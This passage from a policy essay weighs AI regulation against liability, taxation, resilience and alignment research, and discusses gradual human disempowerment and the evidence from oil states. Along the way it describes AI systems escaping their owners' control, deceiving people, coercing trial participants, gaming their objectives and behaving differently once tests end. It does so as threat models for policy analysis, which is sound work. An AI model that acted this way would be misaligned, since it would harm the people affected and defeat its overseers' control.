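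Developers may not be able to leave so easily. They would have to find new data centres and persuade their staff to move, and the government could still make supervision a condition of selling to customers in the country. Publishing a model would put it beyond any examiner's control, but the company would also give away what it had hoped to sell.

Banks depend on the government partly because the law made them dependent. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. It could likewise offer AI developers something they would hate to lose, such as public contracts or some protection from lawsuits, and require supervision in return. The difference between banks and AI companies may therefore come largely from current law, which Congress could change.

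Koonin himself would keep much of the bank model. He proposes mandatory records and praises the bank examiner's continuous contact and power to require fixes. If developers would flee a bank examiner, some might also flee these requirements, so he presumably expects the burden to be light enough that they would stay. He rejects approval before release because it implies that a government can stop a technology that others will develop anyway. He also warns that record-keeping duties that sound simple in a statute can become bureaucratic labyrinths.

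His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that one country can end a race by restraining its own companies, but it is a much weaker objection to a domestic rule against losing control of a system inside a domestic company, because the danger and the company are both within the regulator's jurisdiction.

### What states need from people

Koonin assumes that democratic governments will keep using their power over companies for the public's benefit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will last if AI replaces people in most kinds of work.

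Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people for two reasons. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and institutions need people in order to function. The researchers suspect that this need matters more than we notice, because we have never seen an economy or a state that didn't depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. Companies make what consumers want because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because they work.

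States depend on people too. Even a dictator has to keep the police and the army on his side. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. Kulveit and colleagues believe this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies, about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law.

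AI could weaken this dependence in several ways:

- *Taxes.* Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so they lose money when their citizens are sick, badly educated or out of work. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from the profits of AI companies and would have less reason to invest in people.
- *Police and armies.* Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families of its soldiers risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would remove this check. AI surveillance might also let the police identify and stop a protest movement before it grew, so citizens could no longer fall back on revolt.
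- *Administration.* Officials can question an order or use their discretion when they apply it. AI systems could work without rest, and if the government controlled them successfully, they would not take bribes or build up rival centres of power. Those are attractive qualities in an official, but a ruler with bad intentions would find them attractive too.
- *Courts and laws.* People write, interpret and enforce the laws that protect citizens from the state. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law might become so complicated that nobody could use it without an AI system's help.

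A ministry might automate an office just to save money, or an army might replace soldiers because a neighbouring army already has. Kulveit and colleagues think a state could automate much of its work while crime fell and public services improved. Elections might continue, although politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

In the milder outcome they describe, people remain comfortable but have little influence over what happens. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. The state might then treat its population as a threat or an inconvenience.

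An obvious objection is that powerful people want to stay powerful. A minister or a shareholder could ask a reliable AI system whether a proposed reform would leave them with no control, and reject it if so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such caution would be a competitive disadvantage, since a company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. The strength of this reply depends on how large that disadvantage is, and on whether cautious companies and states disappear or merely grow more slowly. A few people might also keep control while everyone else lost it, a concentration of power that most citizens would have little reason to prefer.

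### Why the regulator is part of the problem

A food inspector's authority does not shrink when the food gets worse, but an AI regulator's authority would be less secure because it comes from the same state that AI is changing. The regulator's budget might come largely from taxes on the companies it supervised, and its staff might need AI systems to understand what those companies were doing. The voters who wanted strict rules would also have less economic power.

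This argument goes further than regulatory capture. When an industry captures an agency, the legislature can usually still repair the damage, because voters and courts still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken legislatures, voters and courts at about the same time. As an example of how influence spreads, they cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape public attitudes as well as government policy. Those attitudes then made the policy easier to defend. AI companies could become much richer than tobacco companies ever were.

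They also claim that using one institution to correct another can "shift the burden". Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People have money again, so companies have a reason to serve them. But people now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the government later turned against some of its citizens, it could cut their payments, and they would no longer have the economic power they might once have used to resist.

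The same could happen with culture. A state might restrict manipulative AI propaganda to protect public debate, and so gain more control over what people read and say. One remedy would be to give voters more direct power over the state, but that would also make the state more vulnerable to any manipulation that had already influenced the voters.

The claim is plausible as a warning but would be too strong as a general law. Many states already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and these pensioners still vote and often have considerable political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably answer that pensioners live among workers and taxpayers whom the state still needs. But that answer implies that redistribution becomes dangerous mainly after the state stops needing most people.

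### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need relatively little money from their citizens because they live on other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments grow more independent of their people when they no longer need to tax them. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the idea as "no taxation, no representation".

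Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. Many countries with oil are autocracies, but something else in their history could explain both the autocracy and their reliance on oil. A country with weak institutions, for instance, might fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 onward. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to harm democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected. A 2009 study by Gurses used a similar method and reached a similar conclusion.

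Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies. Large sums went directly to the state only after that.

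The timing fits the theory well. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers and about five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross also object that the count of 53 countries has no comparison group. Most oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but other states progressed much further.

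Lall later re-examined the question with a different method for handling missing data and found, as Andersen and Ross had, that oil had a negative effect only after the nationalisations. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) adds evidence from 36 countries in which oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

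The mechanism is probably real, at least since about 1980, but it is narrower than the comparison with AI requires. Andersen and Ross think the most credible version is about autocracies, which become less likely to democratise when they collect a lot of oil money, whereas the fear about AI is largely that existing democracies will decay. Haber and Menaldo reported in a 2007 draft of their article that resource dependence was not associated with the undermining of democracy either, and the later dispute has mostly been about autocracies. Canada and the United States were both significant oil producers in 1960 and stayed democratic, although neither government relied mainly on oil revenue.

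The comparison with oil may also understate the problem. Rentier states still need people as soldiers, clerks and judges, even if they don't need their taxes, and AI could replace people in those jobs too. Oil also runs out, and the 2022 study suggests that governments then need their taxpayers again. AI revenue might never decline in that way, so governments might never regain that need.

The history of nationalisation suggests that oil weakened democracy when governments captured the profits, not when foreign companies kept them. If AI is similar, a state that funds itself mainly by taxing or owning AI companies would create the same condition. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this danger, but the state might then have no money for citizens who have lost their jobs, and the companies would keep the power that comes with the profits. The oil studies don't establish whether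 that would be worse than a state dependent on AI revenue.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse, in which companies use their influence to gain more while the public looks on. Jedlička argues that in real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

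Jedlička cites earlier resistance to automation by the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and by farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has also begun, with hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and a strike by American screenwriters that won them rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He can imagine politics dividing into a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and one of radicals who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

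He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, so it might absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. China's Communist Party could control how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of power, but countries with such different institutions might follow different paths.

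Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing that outcome. Forecasts that treat the public as passive miss this possibility, and regulation is one form the public's resistance could take.

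Resistance might still fail. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also admits that a government that suppressed a revolt might become stronger, and that people could permanently lose control of AI even without a conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider rebellion, but expect advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons to make it much harder. We cannot test that prediction with the nineteenth-century examples, because the authorities still needed soldiers to put down the Luddites.

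Differences between countries could also support either side of the argument. If Europe protected human work successfully, other countries could learn from it. But if the protection made Europe poorer and weaker than its rivals, its governments would face pressure to abandon it. Much depends on the size of that economic cost, which neither paper estimates.

### Whether this favours early rules or late ones

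Kulveit and colleagues propose some regulation themselves. Their rules would require human oversight of critical decisions, forbid AI systems from acting alone in certain fields, and restrict the assets AI systems may own. They would combine these rules with taxes on AI revenue, better democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. They also want governments and researchers to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make.

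They say such limits on AI's influence would "likely serve mostly as stopgaps". Each one gives up some economic value, so companies would have a reason to get around it, and countries that refused to adopt it could pull ahead. But they also say that preventing gradual disempowerment will require "comprehensive regulation", along with international coordination, new research and major social changes. They say nobody yet has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing it.

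People who cite this theory as a reason to put regulation second should therefore be careful about timing. The theory predicts that as governments come to need citizens less, citizens will find it harder to get good rules. If that is right, citizens have the most influence now, while governments still depend on their taxes and work. If they wait for experience, as Cochrane recommends, they could lose the power to use what they learn.

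Some early rules would also need little foresight. A legislature could require human judges in criminal trials, or human officers in command of armed police, without knowing how capable AI will be in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies employing people must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social contributions, while companies using AI systems instead bear few such costs. Existing law therefore gives companies a reason to replace people.

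The theory gives less support to other early measures. If a government made AI profits its main source of revenue, or gave an agency wide control over what AI systems could write, the state might depend less on its citizens. Those who accept the theory have reason to ask whether each rule would make the government need people more or less.

Koonin's argument also implies, although he does not say so, that if states become more tempted to cheat as AI becomes more useful to their armies, they would find it easier to reach an agreement now than in ten years. He would probably answer that states would break the agreement later anyway. But a few years of partial restraint could still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI systems easier to inspect.

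Early rules against gradual disempowerment might have to last a long time, which conflicts with Dickinson and Frazier's advice to legislators about sunset clauses. A sunset clause makes sense when a rule is likely to be wrong and legislators will still be able to write a better one. But a rule that protects human judges might come up for renewal just when the government needed people less and had less reason to renew it. Making the rule permanent would avoid this, but would also make it harder to correct if the fear of disempowerment turned out to be mistaken.

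## What the critics would put first instead

Most critics of regulation want something else done about AI's long-term problems. Some would make society harder to damage, so that less depends on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Others would spread the income from AI more widely, find technical ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or make developers pay for the dangers they create.

### Defence and resilience

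In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand the misuse or failure of AI. They expect AI to spread about as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

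Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful however AI develops. Governments could support a free press, hire technical staff, pay for research on AI risks and set up early-warning systems. They could also require developers to be open about high-stakes systems and to report harmful incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage competition and open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere can use good AI. They admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared, so they recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

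They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people and countries that have powerful AI, for instance through licences or export controls. A society that relies on such limits has few other defences if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Limits also leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw can affect all their users at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

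Kapoor and Narayanan support this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) with the history of software that searches for security flaws automatically. Anyone could download these programs, which have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. They became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without restricting AI.

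The history also has a worse side. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk because many have weak defences. The comparison with software may also be too hopeful for biology, since a company can sometimes fix a program within hours but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

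In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a similar programme defensive acceleration. He would speed up technologies that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and manipulation. He gives the example of a new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the virus after a software update. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to end the epidemic within two months.

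He also wants these technologies to work without a central authority, because the authority may be the danger. He expects that where attack is easier than defence, there will be either a constant risk of catastrophe or a strong protector who takes charge permanently. He therefore intends defensive acceleration to reduce the concentration of power as well as the damage from widely available dangerous AI.

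The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be time. If superhuman AI is only a few years away, the air filters and secure computers will not be ready. He accepts this and would add liability in that case. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several major international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so a government could not easily exempt its army.

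Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what takes a supercomputer today. They would allow time to build the defences. But a worldwide switch for AI hardware would be one of the strictest forms of regulation anyone has proposed, so his position gives little support to the view that defence can replace regulation if powerful AI arrives soon.

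Defence could also fail because one developer pulls too far ahead. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The leader might then overpower everyone else before their defences caught up.

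Koonin would put defence ahead of restraint because he doubts that restraint can work worldwide. He wants governments to harden critical infrastructure, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and protect models from theft. He compares this to civil defence. He also wants the United States to stay at the frontier as a goal in itself, which is harder to reconcile with the problem of AI races because trying to stay ahead gives rivals another reason to hurry.

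None of these defences does much about gradual disempowerment either. A factory can have excellent computer security and still replace all its workers.

Resilience also requires a lot from governments. Kapoor and Narayanan say it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has so far done little. Critics who think officials are too slow or too ignorant to regulate AI have reason to doubt that the same officials will organise this well. But resilience can help even when only some institutions act. A hospital that secures its own computers is safer even if the next hospital does nothing, whereas a limit on dangerous models can fail completely if one person publishes such a model.

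Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. That is true of securing a hospital, but not of the transparency and reporting duties in their earlier essay. Others who accept the "normal technology" label draw conclusions from it that are more favourable to regulation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali recalls that states and Congress regulated prices when railroads controlled 90 per cent of coal transport, and suggests similar tools for the three companies that dominate cloud computing. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that the case against strong intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

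The case for defence does not depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that label but argues that the policy conclusions may be right, because slowing AI down would also slow the defenders. This argument is stronger against a general pause than against a narrow rule, such as one on publishing models that can design pathogens.

### Making developers pay

In most accident cases, a victim who sues has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took too little care. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as using dynamite, the defendant pays even if the victim can't prove negligence. Supporters think this suits advanced AI because nobody yet knows how much care would be enough.

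The economist Robin Hanson proposes one version in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control before they act. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it is not. He reasons that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, in which a system tried to escape and failed, or escaped but could do little damage. If near misses were very expensive, developers would try to prevent them, which would also make the disaster less likely.

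He would set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the developer owes, and H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers choose M, a sum greater than zero, and F, a number greater than one. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
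- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Suppose a system does $10 million of harm (H), M is also $10 million, F is 2, and six of the conditions contributed. M and H add up to $20 million, and each condition doubles that sum. Six doublings multiply it by 64, so the developer owes $1.28 billion. With none of the conditions it would owe $20 million, and with all eight $5.12 billion. M matters most when a near miss hurts almost nobody, because without it the developer would owe almost nothing, however alarming the system's behaviour was.

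Hanson would require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay damages. He later added that some of the money should go to a wider group than the victims, presumably so that nobody profits from being harmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, said he could see the scheme helping "if this liability regime were enforced worldwide". That condition would be hard to meet, and Koonin's doubts about worldwide rules apply to it too.

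Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from harms that no court could compensate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid compensation for all the deaths. If everyone died, nobody could sue. Insurance wouldn't make up the shortfall, because current policies, as he understands it, only go up to about $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

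Weil would charge developers for the catastrophe they risked when a smaller accident reveals the risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. The patients would receive ordinary compensation. The court would then ask how badly the same system might have failed, given what its developer knew or should have known, and add punitive damages for that risk. The punitive damages would be higher if preventing this kind of accident would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

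In Weil's example, the probability that a system kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it kills everyone is 1 in a million. On average, those risks amount to 100 and about 8,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, they come to roughly $81 billion, though courts usually value deaths somewhat lower than regulators do. If the developer could expect to escape a lawsuit half the time, the award would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

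At these values, even a one in a million chance of extinction costs about $80 billion, and a one in a thousand chance costs $80 trillion. Damages beyond what a company owns add no deterrence, so punitive damages work best for risks that are already fairly small. Weil accepts that some awards would be too large to collect, so he also relies on compulsory insurance. A regulator would decide how much cover a system needed, and a developer that could not get that cover could not deploy the system.

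He also objects that Hanson's formula gives every condition the same weight, and that many of the conditions are matters of degree, since a system might be only partly self-improving. Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil's method comes closer to measuring what matters, the size of the risk, but a jury would have to estimate that risk from conflicting expert testimony. He thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as juries don't consistently estimate too high or too low.

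Both schemes depend on near misses, or at least on developers expecting them. A system clever enough to wait until it could succeed might never cause one. Weil also worries that developers might remove the failures that lead to lawsuits without removing the underlying danger.

Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because the government does not need to know how to make AI safe. Weil would leave that question to the companies, which have most of the expertise. People in the field call the extra cost of building a system that does what its makers intend an "alignment tax". Weil wants liability to impose a larger "misalignment tax", so that a developer saves money by waiting six months for better safety tools. This could slow a race between companies that face the same courts, but not a race between states, and Buterin notes that liability would not apply to armies.

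Buterin would also consider making the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage everyone to improve security, including people who have nothing to do with AI. But a hospital could then face a ruinous bill for an attack it was a victim of.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another interview with Weil, introduces liability as a framework that can adapt to new technologies without new legislation. This is reasonable for ordinary injuries, but less so for catastrophic risk. Weil told AXRP that judges could treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like dynamite, but probably won't do so on their own. He thinks courts are even less likely to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but a state legislature could make both changes.

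Recent proposals for strict liability have taken the form of statutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause. Bonneville's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains that the European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability but has a new Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products. Courts may presume that a product was defective if the company broke the requirements of the AI Act, so the regulation can make it easier for victims in Europe to sue.

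Insurance has its own problems. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that report, say that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the companies are also liable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it is supposed to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth.

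Critics of regulation do not all agree on liability either. Kevin Frazier and Dickinson would fall back on the common law, but Frazier has also supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, partly to prevent a patchwork of state liability laws. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium would leave a vacuum.

### Ownership and taxation

Liability would do little about gradual disempowerment, which might never lead to a lawsuit. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine address this problem in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare AI with oil revenue. They argue that once AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will lose much of their selfish reason to invest in people, even if those in charge wish nobody harm.

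Drago and Laine also doubt that a state income would protect people for long. They want developers to build tools that help workers rather than replace them, so that people stay economically useful. They also want people to run AI that they control themselves, rather than rely on AI controlled by a distant company. They would combine this with stronger democratic institutions and with defences against AI disasters, which would give governments less excuse to centralise control.

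This would protect people only while a person using an AI tool does better work than the tool alone. After that, owning the tool might still bring in money, but an employer would not need the owner. The incentives also work against the proposal from the start, since a company will usually pay more for software that replaces a worker, and so saves a whole salary, than for software that helps one.

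*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead. Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and developers often charge customers by the token. The tax would be added to that price. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government would receive ten cents for every dollar a developer charged.

They use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) to show why governments may need the money. The largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work is

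(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. As an illustration, let ε be 1. If capital receives 40 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most 37.5 per cent of national income. If capital receives 90 per cent, the limit falls to about 9 per cent.

The tax would fall where the customer is, not where the developer keeps its computers. A country with no AI companies could then still collect revenue, and developers could not avoid the tax just by moving to a data centre abroad. Cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report them. If an auditor could not verify the count from outside the model, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway has done with oil. As a last resort, developers would have to open the model to auditors,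 which Irwin and colleagues admit is the only method that would work for now.

They want governments to pass the tax while governments still have an incentive to do so. They share the fear that a government living on taxes from AI will have less reason to look after its citizens. Their account of oil states is careless in places. For example, they describe most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim.

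To address the worry about innovation, Irwin and colleagues also suggest that the tax should begin only after AI has produced transformative growth or very large profits. The two positions are compatible if legislators pass the law now and let it take effect later, an approach much like the sunrise clauses Dickinson and Frazier recommend. However, a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the law before the tax began.

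A more serious problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, because taxing it could distort investment. If a bank replaced a thousand clerks with an AI system, it would apparently pay no token tax, because it is a business customer, and it would no longer pay payroll taxes for the clerks. The tax might raise revenue, but it would do little to correct the advantage that current taxes give machines over workers, which is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing AI.

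The tax might also be hard to enforce. A company could run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no cloud provider would count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest studying international registers of advanced chips, but such registers would require a good deal of regulation. Irwin and colleagues also recommend that countries introduce the tax together, because the United States might threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services.

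A token tax could still be safer than a government relying on oil-like profits. It raises money only when residents buy AI services, so the government still has some reason to want them to have money to spend. That reason would weaken if most of their money came from the government. Irwin and colleagues mention public ownership as a possible supplement, such as a sovereign wealth fund that holds shares in AI companies. The fund could pay dividends to citizens, but someone would have to stop the government from controlling the shares for its own purposes.

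### Alignment research

Alignment research is the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. If it succeeded, it would address loss of control at the source. It might also depend little on regulation, because developers want their products to follow instructions and would probably adopt a cheap, reliable method without being required to.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard misalignment as an engineering problem. They expect organisations to stop using a robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, and to test any system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They mention an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and its designers could see that something was wrong.

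A system that behaved well during tests and badly afterwards would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep further safeguards around it. How well this works depends partly on progress in interpretability research. Koonin thinks the market underfunds this research because everyone benefits from the findings whether or not they paid for them, so he wants governments to fund it.

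He also expects interpretability to make oversight easier, since developers do not fully understand what today's models do. A regulator with a good test for hidden goals could write a much better rule, so research would help prepare for regulation. This also supports Weil's view that policy cannot remove the technical problem, because a developer that follows every known precaution could still release a dangerous system that nobody had reason to suspect.

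However, making one AI system safe does not make other systems safe. Suppose a careful company discovers how to make its AI completely obedient, but the method adds a year to development. A rival that fears losing the market may skip it. If the method adds little delay, the rival will probably use it, but its AI will then obey a company that may want to attack a power grid or overthrow a government. Other people can also retrain an aligned open-weight model to do things its developer meant it to refuse.

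A safe AI system that was powerful enough might protect people against unsafe ones, for instance by finding security flaws first. But if it were strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, whoever directed it would have enormous power over the rest of the world. Buterin wants defences that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Obedient AI could also make gradual disempowerment easier, because employers and governments would have fewer reasons to keep people in jobs it could do.

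### Rivals to regulation, and laws under another name

A tax or a change in liability needs legislation without being regulation in the narrow sense. But several of the proposals contain duties that do fit the definition:

| Proposal | What a legislature would have to do |
|---|---|
| Rewards for finding software flaws, alignment research inside companies | Nothing |
| Public interpretability research, better security for hospitals and schools | Spend money |
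| Hanson's or Weil's additional damages | Change the law of liability |
| A token tax | Pass a tax, and require cloud companies to keep records |
| Incident reports, compulsory insurance, screening of DNA orders | Regulate |
| Buterin's limit on computing hardware | Regulate, and reach agreement with other states |

Weil's scheme comes close to licensing once insurance is compulsory. The developer cannot deploy its system until an insurer agrees to cover it, and a regulator decides how much cover is enough. But unlike a licensing agency, an insurer has its own money at stake and can respond to new evidence without waiting for a new statute. Weil thinks liability and regulation can work together, provided that any new regulation explicitly preserves the right to sue.

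Some proposals conflict with regulation because doing one prevents the other. A government cannot encourage the release of the most capable open-weight models and also restrict who has them. A legislature could also trade lawsuits against regulation, either by giving developers immunity in return for following its rules or by blocking state regulation in the hope that courts will be enough. Most other proposals compete with regulation only for money and political attention. For example, a government could fund interpretability research and require incident reports in the same year.

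The measures that need no legislation, such as private alignment research, mainly address loss of control and misuse. The critics offer much less in place of regulation for a race between states. Defence might limit the damage, but Buterin's hardware limit is the only measure in the table that would directly hold every contender back, and it would need the kind of international agreement that Koonin expects states to break.

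## The case for regulating now or preparing to

Supporters of regulation think binding rules matter most when developers or states race one another, a problem the alternatives to regulation do little about. Some want strict rules on advanced AI now, while others mainly want governments to prepare so that they can act quickly and competently if a danger becomes clear.

### Rules that serve present and future

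Many supporters of regulation want it to address both present and future harms. The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that both kinds of harm require oversight at the same stages: design, training, deployment, and the fine-tuning (further training) that changes a model's behaviour after release.

Faults can arise at any stage. Amazon's hiring algorithm marked down women because it had learned from records of a time when men were hired more often. That fault came from training, so an inspector who looked only at how managers used the software would have found it late. Another system was given the goal of sorting data quickly, and deleting the data turned out to be the quickest way to meet that goal. Its designers had specified the goal badly, and the same mistake in a much more capable system could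 do far more damage.

Tokson and colleagues' main example of a rule with two purposes is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers can check whether a chatbot produces abusive text, and also how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Rules on the ownership and governance of AI companies could likewise help make those companies obey existing law and give them less reason to rush a release.

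Other arguments for regulating now are political. A legislature that already has an AI statute can amend it when a new danger appears, which is easier than passing a new one. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination, and a legislature could use that support to pass rules that help with both.

The argument about shared stages is fairly convincing, because a regulator needs access to the model, technical staff and legal authority whichever risk it is looking for. But testers who are good at getting a model to produce insults may know nothing about virology, and an agency with twenty testers still has to choose which risks they test for. The political argument is weaker. Tokson and colleagues see "little reason to think" that work on one kind of risk will impede work on another, whereas Leicht thinks advocates have limited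 political capital and can waste it.

Tokson and colleagues also warn that AI may displace a huge part of the workforce while a few people collect the gains. Oversight at these stages would do little about that, since a system that replaces accountants could pass every test.

### Why a careful company needs careful rivals

The competition argument is that a rule can do something a good example cannot. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model for six more months or release it now. The table gives invented values for each outcome in billions of dollars, with A's value first. Each value is net of what that company expects to lose from accidents.

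| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies would rather both be cautious than both race, since each gets 10 instead of 4. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 14 instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 4 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 4. Dasdan finds this social dilemma in AI development.

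Now suppose a law makes any developer that skips the extra tests pay a penalty of 5:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 0 | −1, −1 |

Caution is now the better choice for A whatever B does. A gets 10 instead of 9 if B is cautious, and 0 instead of −1 if B isn't. The same is true for B, so both run the tests, nobody pays the penalty, and each company gets 10. A developer could therefore sincerely ask for a law that threatens to punish it, without hoping to capture the regulator.

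Any penalty above 4 has this effect if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be above 8, because a company weighs the penalty by its chance of being caught.

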